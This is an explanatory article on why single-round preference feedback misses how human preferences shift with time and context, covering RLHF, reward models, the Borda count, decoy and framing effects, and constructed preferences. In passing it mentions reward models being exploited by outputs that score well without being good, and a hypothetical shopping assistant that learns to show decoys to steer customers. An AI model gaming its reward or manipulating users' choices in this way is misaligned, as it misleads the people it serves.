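# Why one round of feedback cannot capture human preferences that change with time and context

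## What one-shot preference elicitation is and what it assumes

Preference elicitation is any procedure that gets people to reveal what they prefer, whether by choosing, rating, ranking or explaining. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to shape a system's behaviour when nobody can write down in advance what good behaviour is. A test can check whether a program runs, but not which of two poems is better or which of two replies would be kinder to someone panicking about a presentation. For such questions, developers ask people and train the system towards the answers people favour.

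One-shot elicitation means collecting a person's preferences in a single session, or in one batch that the developer then treats as fixed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) describe this as the standard way to build AI systems that reflect people's moral views, and say that methods of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values) generally rely on it. The practice assumes that people's answers remain a good guide to what they want later and in other settings, though developers seldom state this assumption.

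### From comparisons to a trained system

The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people's ratings or choices favour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, as its canonical example. OpenAI started with a language model that could only continue text, and tuned it on roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good answers so that it would respond to instructions. The company then collected human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which scores an output to predict how much people will prefer it. Finally, the language model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of human judges, and a reinforcement learning algorithm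 adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The labeller's task is simple by design, since people can often recognize a good answer even when they couldn't write one. But some information is lost as soon as the labels are used. Labellers for early versions of Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, marked their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training used only which response they preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

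To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For a prompt *x* and two responses *A* and *B*, with scores *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*), the probability that a person chooses *A* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If *A* scores 1 point more than *B*, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person chooses *A*. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 points gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. When *A* scores 1 point more than *B*, a labeller who picks *A* adds 0.31 to this loss, while a labeller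 who picks *B* adds 1.31, and training on that choice of *B* narrows the gap.

The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a version of the language model, written π, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *y* is a response the model generates, and the first term is its average score. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the penalty's weight. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and optimising against it without restraint tends to produce responses that score well without being good.

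Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, solves the same problem without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)). Training then directly raises the language model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it still trains on prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response, so it also misses anything those comparisons leave out.

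### What the notation leaves out

The score *r*(*x*, *y*) depends only on the prompt *x* and the response *y*. But a particular person makes each real comparison on a particular day, for some purpose, and perhaps after two hundred earlier comparisons. A fuller function would be *r*(*x*, *y*; *i*, *t*, *c*), where *i* is the person, *t* the time and *c* the context. The standard fit drops *i*, *t* and *c* and pools all the comparisons as though they came from one unchanging source.

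Suppose a person chooses a brief answer over a detailed one 90% of the time in March, but only 10% of the time in September. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores moves from +2.2 to −2.2. If the developer pools equal numbers of choices from the two months, the brief answer wins half the time and the fitted gap is zero. A person who had never cared about length would produce the same result. A developer who collected data only in March would confidently estimate a gap of +2.2, with no sign in the data that it would change.

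Some context can reach the reward model through the prompt. If a user writes that they are a beginner, the model can learn that beginners favour longer explanations. The problem is hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the data the model learns from.

The training stage leaves out time in another way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's action changes the state of its environment, and the agent must then act in the new state. Lambert points out that standard RLHF for language models has no such transitions. The training procedure draws a prompt from a dataset, the model responds, the response receives a score, and the episode ends. In this setup, the response does not determine the next prompt or change the person who reads it. Some developers model longer conversations, and Dynamic Reward MDPs (DR-MDPs) go further by letting the AI's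 actions change the person's reward function, but the basic formulation includes neither.

### Where the assumption of stability comes from

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A reward is a number that a training algorithm is designed to maximize. A recorded choice is evidence of a preference, and deriving a reward from many such choices requires several assumptions.

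Some of these assumptions come from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and choosing rationally amounts to maximising its expected value. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can compare any two options and that the rankings never form a loop. The theorem applies to one set of preferences and does not address whether the person will hold the same set next year. In *Lecture 8*, a talk for a course on RLHF, Lambert treats the theorem as the justification for fitting a single score, and argues that almost none of its conditions hold for the people who label data.

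Stability over time has a more explicit defence in economics. George Stigler and Gary Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. In their account, someone who listens to more music every year has the same tastes as before, but past listening has made music easier to enjoy. They argued that this was a more fruitful way to explain behaviour than appealing to shifting tastes. The assumption of stability is plausible only because their utility function has so many inputs, including a person's own history. A reward model also assumes a stable function, but it leaves out most of those inputs.

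Reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption for a different historical reason. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, traces the field's mathematics to optimal control, where an engineer might minimise the energy a machine uses. In these problems, the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. Researchers later applied this framework to human preferences without changing it much.

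### How far current training depends on snapshots

Preference data is now only one part of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. This method has taken a growing share of the computing effort. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on anyone's preferences, so the objection to one-shot elicitation applies mainly to tone, helpfulness, moral judgement and other matters where no checker exists.

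For these, the leading companies still collect human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, names three relevant sources: people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings; material that OpenAI and its vendors create; and synthetic data from earlier models. It has no separate entry for preference labels. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the training signal comes from human comparisons. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, although companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

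Few of these datasets are one-shot in the most literal sense. Some of the data for GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when the model reached the European market on 3 September. Vendors of preference data typically deliver it in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000, and Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. However, developers collect more data mainly because the model has changed. Comparisons work best when they concern outputs of the model in training or a close relative, so annotators compare new outputs in each batch. To learn whether a given person would still answer last month's question in the same way, the developer would instead have to give that person the old comparison again and keep track of the dates.

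A developer can consult an AI judge at any time, but the judge's standards come from its training data and the instructions in its prompt, so its feedback indirectly reflects preferences from an earlier time. Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgement at under one cent, against a dollar or more for a human one, and suggests as a rule of thumb that AI data is less noisy than human data but more systematically biased. The lower noise does not help a developer detect changes in people's preferences. If an AI judge returns the same verdict in January and June, that shows only that the judge has stayed the same, as expected of a model whose training ended before January.

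Written constitutions, documents that set out the values a model should act on, are a harder case. In the original version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model receives a prompt, two responses and a principle from the constitution, and picks the response that fits the principle better. These picks then train a reward model, just as human choices would. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reports that the approach has evolved considerably since, but that Claude models still use the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI also relies on written norms, and says in its account of GPT-5.5 that reasoning helps its models follow the company's guidelines and policies.

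Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is dated January 2026, so it is also a snapshot, though of what the company decided rather than what users chose. According to The Decoder, a news site, Anthropic calls it a "living document", and the company can revise it between models without recruiting labellers. Unlike a table of past choices, a principle can also contain a condition, and it can include an instruction to find out what this user wants today. Such a text specifies a procedure rather than an answer, so the objection that preferences change applies to it much less, provided that the trained model follows it. Lambert notes that the path from written specification to data to behaviour remains largely unaudited.

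Rubrics fall somewhere between the two. A rubric is a checklist, usually written by a language model, for grading responses to one prompt. For a request to suggest five mysterious artefacts for a museum, the list might require exactly five items, each from a different culture and period. Criteria like these follow from the request and do not go out of date. Others, such as whether the prose is engaging, depend on someone's taste. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that learned to write rubrics for long research reports from a fixed dataset of human choices between reports. With one of the language models in the study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, training on human preferences alone produced rubrics that agreed with 64.8% of the human choices in the test set. Adding rewards for format and for quality as judged by an AI raised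 this only to 65.7%. Nearly all of the agreement came from training on the human choices, so these rubrics still rely on a snapshot of preferences.

### The argument against a single round

The case against one-shot elicitation draws on several research traditions, and its proponents do not all state it the same way. Combined, their versions have five premises.

1. Preferences vary with context. What a person wants from an answer may depend on the task, the alternatives on offer and the company they are in.
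2. Some answers are produced by the question. A person with no settled view may put one together on the spot, from whatever considerations the wording makes salient. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.
3. Preferences change over time, through experience, new information or reflection.
4. One round of data cannot separate these. A single recorded choice is compatible with a firm conviction, a passing mood, an effect of wording, or a view that the person is about to abandon.
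5. A system that optimises the resulting estimate acts later, elsewhere, and on people it can influence.

Therefore one round of preference data is not an adequate target for an AI system.

The conclusion concerns what a system should aim for, so someone can accept it and still regard a batch of comparisons as valuable evidence, just as a doctor can value a blood test without basing a patient's treatment on it for life. The argument also doesn't need all of its claims about human psychology. Even if preferences never changed over time, a single round could mislead if they varied a great deal with context and the data did not reveal that variation. The argument depends more on its claim about where and when the system acts. If a system answered the same question for the same person an hour later, and had no effect on that person, it would lose little by relying on the first reply.

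How much error is tolerable depends on the use. Keswani and colleagues contrast a recommender with an outdated model of someone's taste in films with a system that allocates medical resources by a policy its user has since replaced with a fairer one. A defender of current practice could therefore accept every premise of the case against one-shot elicitation and still argue that, for most uses, the errors are small and the next model will correct them. Frequent retraining does shorten the delay, but it does less about the model's influence on people's preferences, because the people whose choices train the next model have spent the months in between using the current one.

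## Preferences that depend on context

A preference depends on context when a person ranks one option above another in some circumstances and reverses the ranking in others, without changing their mind. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues borrow this distinction and argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons labellers make are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

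### Reasons, states and menus

People often have good reason to want different things in different situations. A programmer may want a blunt list of mistakes when their code keeps crashing, but gentleness when writing about a parent's death. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness suits many people, but not someone with certain health conditions.

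A person's physical or emotional state can also change what they choose, as when someone shops for food while hungry. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues imagine a labeller under acute stress who compares two replies to a request for advice on stress, one offering practical steps and the other sympathy. The labeller picks sympathy because they need it at that moment, and training then pushes the model towards sympathy for everyone. The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often moods affect real ratings.

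People's choices also depend on which other options are available, even options that almost nobody picks. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with two attributes listed for each option. One six-pack of beer, for example, cost 80 cents less than another but scored 20 points lower on quality, so neither was better on both counts. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a beer that cost as much as the cheaper one but scored 10 points lower than it on quality. This decoy was worse than the cheaper beer but still beat the higher-quality beer on price.

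Adding a decoy made students more likely to choose the option that outclassed it. In one pairing, car A's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. *Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)*, a summary of the experiment, reports an average rise of 9.2 percentage points. The effect was much weaker among the 93 students who chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The favoured option's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier choices.

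These results break a rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the chance that someone picks an option already on it. Most models of choice obey this rule, including Duncan Luce's extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer menus. If each option has one fixed score, a decoy cannot change the odds between the other two.

Decoys may not matter much for training language models, because labellers often compare just two responses. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) also reports that the decoy effect typically disappears when people taste a drink, or see a photograph of a hotel room, instead of reading a number for its quality. Reading two essays is more like tasting the drink than reading the number. Menu effects also aren't always mistakes, since the other options can give someone a reason to choose differently. Huber and colleagues describe a woman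 in a small town who won't buy a hat if the shop has a second one just like it, because a neighbour might wear the duplicate.

### What a pooled score conceals

Suppose a teacher often asks a chatbot how antibiotics work, always in the same words. Half the time she is reading for herself, and she picks a technical answer, *A*, over a simple one, *B*, in 90% of comparisons. The other half of the time she is preparing a lesson for ten-year-olds, and she picks *A* in only 10%. In the pooled data, she picks *A* 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time. A reward model trained on this data therefore gives the two answers equal scores, although she clearly prefers one of them in each context.

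The arithmetic is the same as for the person whose taste flipped between March and September, but newer data would not help here, because both contexts recur every week. The developer would need a record of what the teacher was doing. With that record, a system could match her preference 90% of the time, while always giving the same answer would match it only half the time.

If one context is more common, the reward model fits a clear preference that is still wrong in the other context. Suppose the teacher reads for herself 80% of the time. *A* then wins 74% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap is about 1.05 in its favour. A system that maximises the score would always give the technical answer, even when she is preparing a lesson and would reject it nine times out of ten.

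### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference learning does when such information is missing. In their model, option *a* has utility *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context. It could be the day of the week, the labeller's identity, the criterion the labeller was applying or random error in their judgement. The learning algorithm receives only the winner of each comparison. Their main theorem shows that the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

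$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons between *a* and *b* that *a* wins across all contexts, with *p*(*a*, *a*) = 1/2. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often.

Training stops when no change to any score would reduce the loss. At that point, if there is no penalty on large scores, the formula predicts the same total number of wins for each option as it actually had. An option with more total wins must therefore have a higher score, regardless of how its individual match-ups went or how much was at stake in them.

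A case from the proofs has three options:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| *b* | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| *c* | 2 in every context | 2.0 | 0.33 |

In every context where *b* is worth 1, *a* is worth 0. So *a* wins 60% of its comparisons with *b* and 60% with *c*, while *b* wins 90% of its comparisons with *c*. The Borda count of *a* is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, and that of *b* is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these data scores *b* at 1.17, *a* at 1.03 and *c* at 0, so a system that optimises the score would choose *b*. A system that maximises average utility would choose *a*, which is worth more than twice as much on average.

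A majority vote would also choose *a*, which beats every other option head to head. Voting theory calls such an option the Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select Condorcet winners among the known defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda rule. Option *b* comes first only because it does so well against *c*, the worst option on average. If the developer removes *c*, *a* moves ahead. The fitting procedure thus produces something like a decoy effect, even if none of the people who gave feedback are prone to one.

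A better algorithm cannot fully fix this, because choices alone may not show which option is better on average. Suppose *a* is always worth 0, and *b* is worth 3 or −1 in equally common contexts, so *b* averages 1. If *b* is instead worth 1 or −3, it averages −1. Each option wins half the comparisons in both cases, so no method that receives only the winners can tell the cases apart.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the hidden context adds random variation of the same kind to every option independently, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. Ordinary carelessness among labellers may be close to this. Pooling causes problems when context affects some options much more than others, as it does with a blunt reply to someone in grief.

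Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can become. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Their model mixes users with different utilities, but these users could instead represent one person in different contexts. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how closely choices follow them. If the model can move freely away from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β. If there is a limit on how far the model may move, distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, keeps distortion to about β/2. No method can guarantee less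 when each user gives only one comparison. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

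where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ warns the developer that a response's value depends on something missing from the data. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels.

They tested both versions on an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers that a model should refuse to give. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each response at the first percentile, near the bottom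 of its range, cut this to 20.3% with the mean-and-deviation version and 13.4% with the ten-level version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. Without this pessimistic scoring, both new versions did worse than the standard model, at 30.5% and 32.1% respectively.

The method can therefore detect that context matters, but it does not identify the context. In the teacher's case, pessimistic scoring would favour the answer with the better worst case, which may not be the one she needs today.

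### Fixing the context first

Pitis and colleagues instead make the context explicit. Their method first settles on a context and then judges the responses within it. For "Why is the sky blue?", the first step would be to settle whether the reader wants the physics or an explanation fit for a five-year-old. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If *c* is the true context and *ĉ* the model's guess, then

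$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is the change in its estimate from guessing the context wrongly. If the first term is small, the remaining problem is to identify the context.

To train and test such models, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 paired examples. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts that favour opposite responses. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the user is either a student in a nutrition class or a student entering a business competition. People who judged 100 examples of each type agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

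Without the context, models scored about 50% on these examples, as the design ensures. When the context was a short criterion, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 86.7% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1%. Fine-tuning on the new data raised the reward model's score to 98.5%. When the context was a description of the user's situation, which takes more interpretation, fine-tuning raised its score from 74.9% to 96.2%.

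Real comparisons proved harder in a test on 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The fine-tuned model agreed with 77.2% of the votes without any context and 78.1% when GPT-4 supplied a plausible context. When GPT-4 was given the person's vote before writing the context, agreement rose to 90.9%. Part of that gain probably comes from the context revealing the vote, but the gap still suggests that finding the right context is now harder than judging answers once the context is known.

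Models can also fail to use context stated in the prompt. In another test, the prompt said that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should score higher. Agreement with the original Chatbot Arena votes should therefore have fallen well below 50%, but it was 64.8% for the original small model and 51.8% for the fine-tuned one.

Later work has found the same weakness. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models given a user's full values and style preferences ranked at most 75% of pairs correctly, although every pair in the dataset is fully decidable with the right context. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses, using prompts that each describe a situation suited to only one of the four. The best model identified the better response in 69.97% of pairs. No model ranked the right response first among the four more than 49.27% of the time,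 compared with 25% for guessing. Larger size did not solve the problem, since the models had up to 685 billion parameters and the best at judging pairs had 8 billion. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) checks for this kind of failure directly by reversing the example preferences in the model's input, leaving the responses unchanged, and counting how often the verdict flips.

### Recording the situation

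All of these methods need context, but most preference datasets contain little of it. Arzberger and colleagues propose "situated annotation", in which labellers record their judgement, the values behind it and the situation in which they made it. They define a situation to include internal factors such as mood and experience, external factors such as culture and company, and features of the AI system such as its tone. They would collect this information from paid labellers during development and from users after release, because developers cannot anticipate every situation in which people will use the system.

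Under the proposal, developers would recruit labellers for the variety of their situations as well as their demographics, and would keep disagreements in the data instead of averaging them away. They would also need new quality checks, since the usual method of planting questions with known answers assumes that each question has one right answer. An existing dataset, PRISM, meets some of these aims. It pairs ratings with detailed sociodemographic data about the raters, and Kirk presents it in *Putting the H Back in RLHF* as a challenge to the assumption that preferences are universal or "acontextual".

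Arzberger and colleagues propose a research agenda that they have not tested. They leave open how to represent a situation, which they say involves a "near infinite" number of factors. Labellers may also be unable to name the factor that influenced their judgment, or unwilling to report their mood or health to an employer.

### Can a fuller description make preferences stable?

A defender of fixed preferences can reply that the preferences in these cases are stable. A blunt answer to a programmer and a blunt answer to a mourner are different options, and a person can rank both consistently for life. On this view, the only change needed is to add the context *z* to the reward model's input, so that *r*(*x*, *y*) becomes *r*(*x*, *z*, *y*). Stigler and Becker defended stable tastes in economics in much the same way, by adding inputs to the utility function.

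Adding context to the input works well when people can name that context. Once the input includes the teacher's purpose, her preferences become two stable gaps of +2.2 and −2.2. Ordinary prompts already provide some of this context. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models trained on the original Anthropic data could infer from the prompt whether helpfulness or harmlessness was at issue. To study hidden context, they had to relabel half of the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt no longer revealed the criterion.

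Stated context helps human judges too, though less. Malaviya and colleagues added up to ten follow-up questions and answers to vague queries, about matters such as budget, expertise and desired length. When both the models and the judges had this context, judges' agreement with the majority verdict rose from 69% to 75% on average across three pairs of language models, but the increase was statistically significant for only one pair. The context also reversed a ranking, as human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without it (the rest were ties), but preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% with it.

 

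The claim that preferences are stable given the context can also become true by definition. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could state which response the person prefers. Judging the responses would then be trivial, but finding the context would be as hard as writing the answer. The claim is informative only if a fairly short list of contexts, drawn up in advance, is enough.

No such list is complete, and Malaviya and colleagues say that theirs, which runs from expertise to political views, is not exhaustive. A model may also do badly with kinds of preference absent from its training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds, in theory and in experiments on synthetic data, that a few recorded choices are not enough for a model to adapt to a new type of person. Adding the time each choice took improved the results.

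Even with a complete list of relevant facts, there would be little data for each context. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 contexts. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and the same number of comparisons would give an average of about 32 per context, covering every topic. Models can partly make up for this by generalising. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to infer a user's profile from 32 choices. With that profile, their model predicted 76.2% of the user's other choices, compared with 52.8% with no profile and 80.3% with the true one. But the five users were synthetic, and each had a fixed profile that applied to every prompt.

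Some contexts should not affect what the system aims for, even though they affect what people choose. A shopping assistant that sees all the options could correctly predict that adding a decoy will raise car A's share of choices from 44% to 66%. If it is rewarded when customers choose car A, it could also learn to display decoys. Including the decoy in the description of the context therefore improves the prediction but makes the target worse. The designer has to decide which contexts give people a reason to choose differently and which sway them without giving one. Recorded choices cannot show the difference, because the woman avoiding a duplicate hat and the student swayed by a decoy violate regularity in the same way.

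## Preferences formed by the question itself

A decoy changes people's choices by adding an option, but a question's wording or answer format can change them even when the options stay the same. Many psychologists think these preferences are constructed, and that people often have no ranking of the options until someone asks for one. If so, preference data partly reflects how the developer asked.

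### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between bets in pairs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

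Someone with a fixed ranking should ask a higher price for the bet they would rather play. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at an average of 3.10 on a four-point scale when their prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

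Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could explain the results. Suppose each student truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, and sometimes errs in choosing or pricing. Let *a* be the share of cases in which students both chose the safer bet and priced it higher, and *d* the share in which they did both for the long shot. Let *b* be the share in which they chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and *c* the share with the opposite reversal. Whatever the two error rates, these shares must satisfy

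$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The observed shares were *a* = 0.085, *b* = 0.425, *c* = 0.031 and *d* = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, so one true preference plus random slips cannot produce these results.

In the researchers' explanation, people process the same information differently in the two tasks. To set a price, they start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but usually not far enough when a win is unlikely. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the odds.

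In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. Eleven of them reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who picked the safer bet all three times but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. His was 100% both for which bet he chose and for which bet he priced higher, so a researcher who repeated only one of the two questions would have concluded that he had a settled preference.

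### Saving lives and losing them

Wording can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

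Each person answered only one version, so the results don't show who would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have changed their answer with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording set in this experiment. They also argue that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it when choosing between losses.

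Similar results appear beyond gambles and epidemics. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a choice between two road-safety programmes. 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups received the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of the preferences inferred from these answers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

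Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions do not read their preferences off a "master list". The experiments cannot fully exclude the possibility that such a list exists and that each method of asking distorts it. Even then, a developer could not tell from the answers whether 67% or 4% is closer to the truth. The same problem arises when a labeller gives response *A* the higher rating but picks *B* in a direct comparison. People are less likely to construct a preference when asked about something familiar, since someone who has disliked coriander for twenty years can remember that.

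### Answers with no opinion behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no view at all. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

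Answers from the first survey predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the second survey should have been the better predictor. Converse therefore proposed that some people held fixed opinions while the rest answered as if tossing a coin. If the coin is fair, 13 in 20 people answering consistently implies that 30% had opinions and 70% were guessing, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, where Converse put the share of people with real opinions below 20%. It fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

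Converse found that people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, but these worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who holds no opinion on the question, so rewording the question will not uncover one. A constructed preference draws on things the person does care about, and the person can give the same answer every time if the question stays the same. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A voter with mixed feelings about housing policy might think of rents one year and taxes the next, so her answers over three surveys could look random.

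### Four kinds of rating

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to the people who label data for AI. They argue that developers have worked hard to combine people's preferences without first checking that the recorded answers are preferences. They divide answers into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as a score from someone who misread the task) and genuine preferences, which may still be only partly formed.

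The researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets with ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to score how similar in meaning two prompts were, and kept pairs that the same person had rated and that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within each person's ratings. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

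These percentages do not measure how often people contradict themselves, because PRISM matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical responses. Someone who scores a good answer and a bad answer to the same question 30 points apart is rating them properly. The PRISM figure is also in doubt, because an appendix to the paper reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent.

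The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

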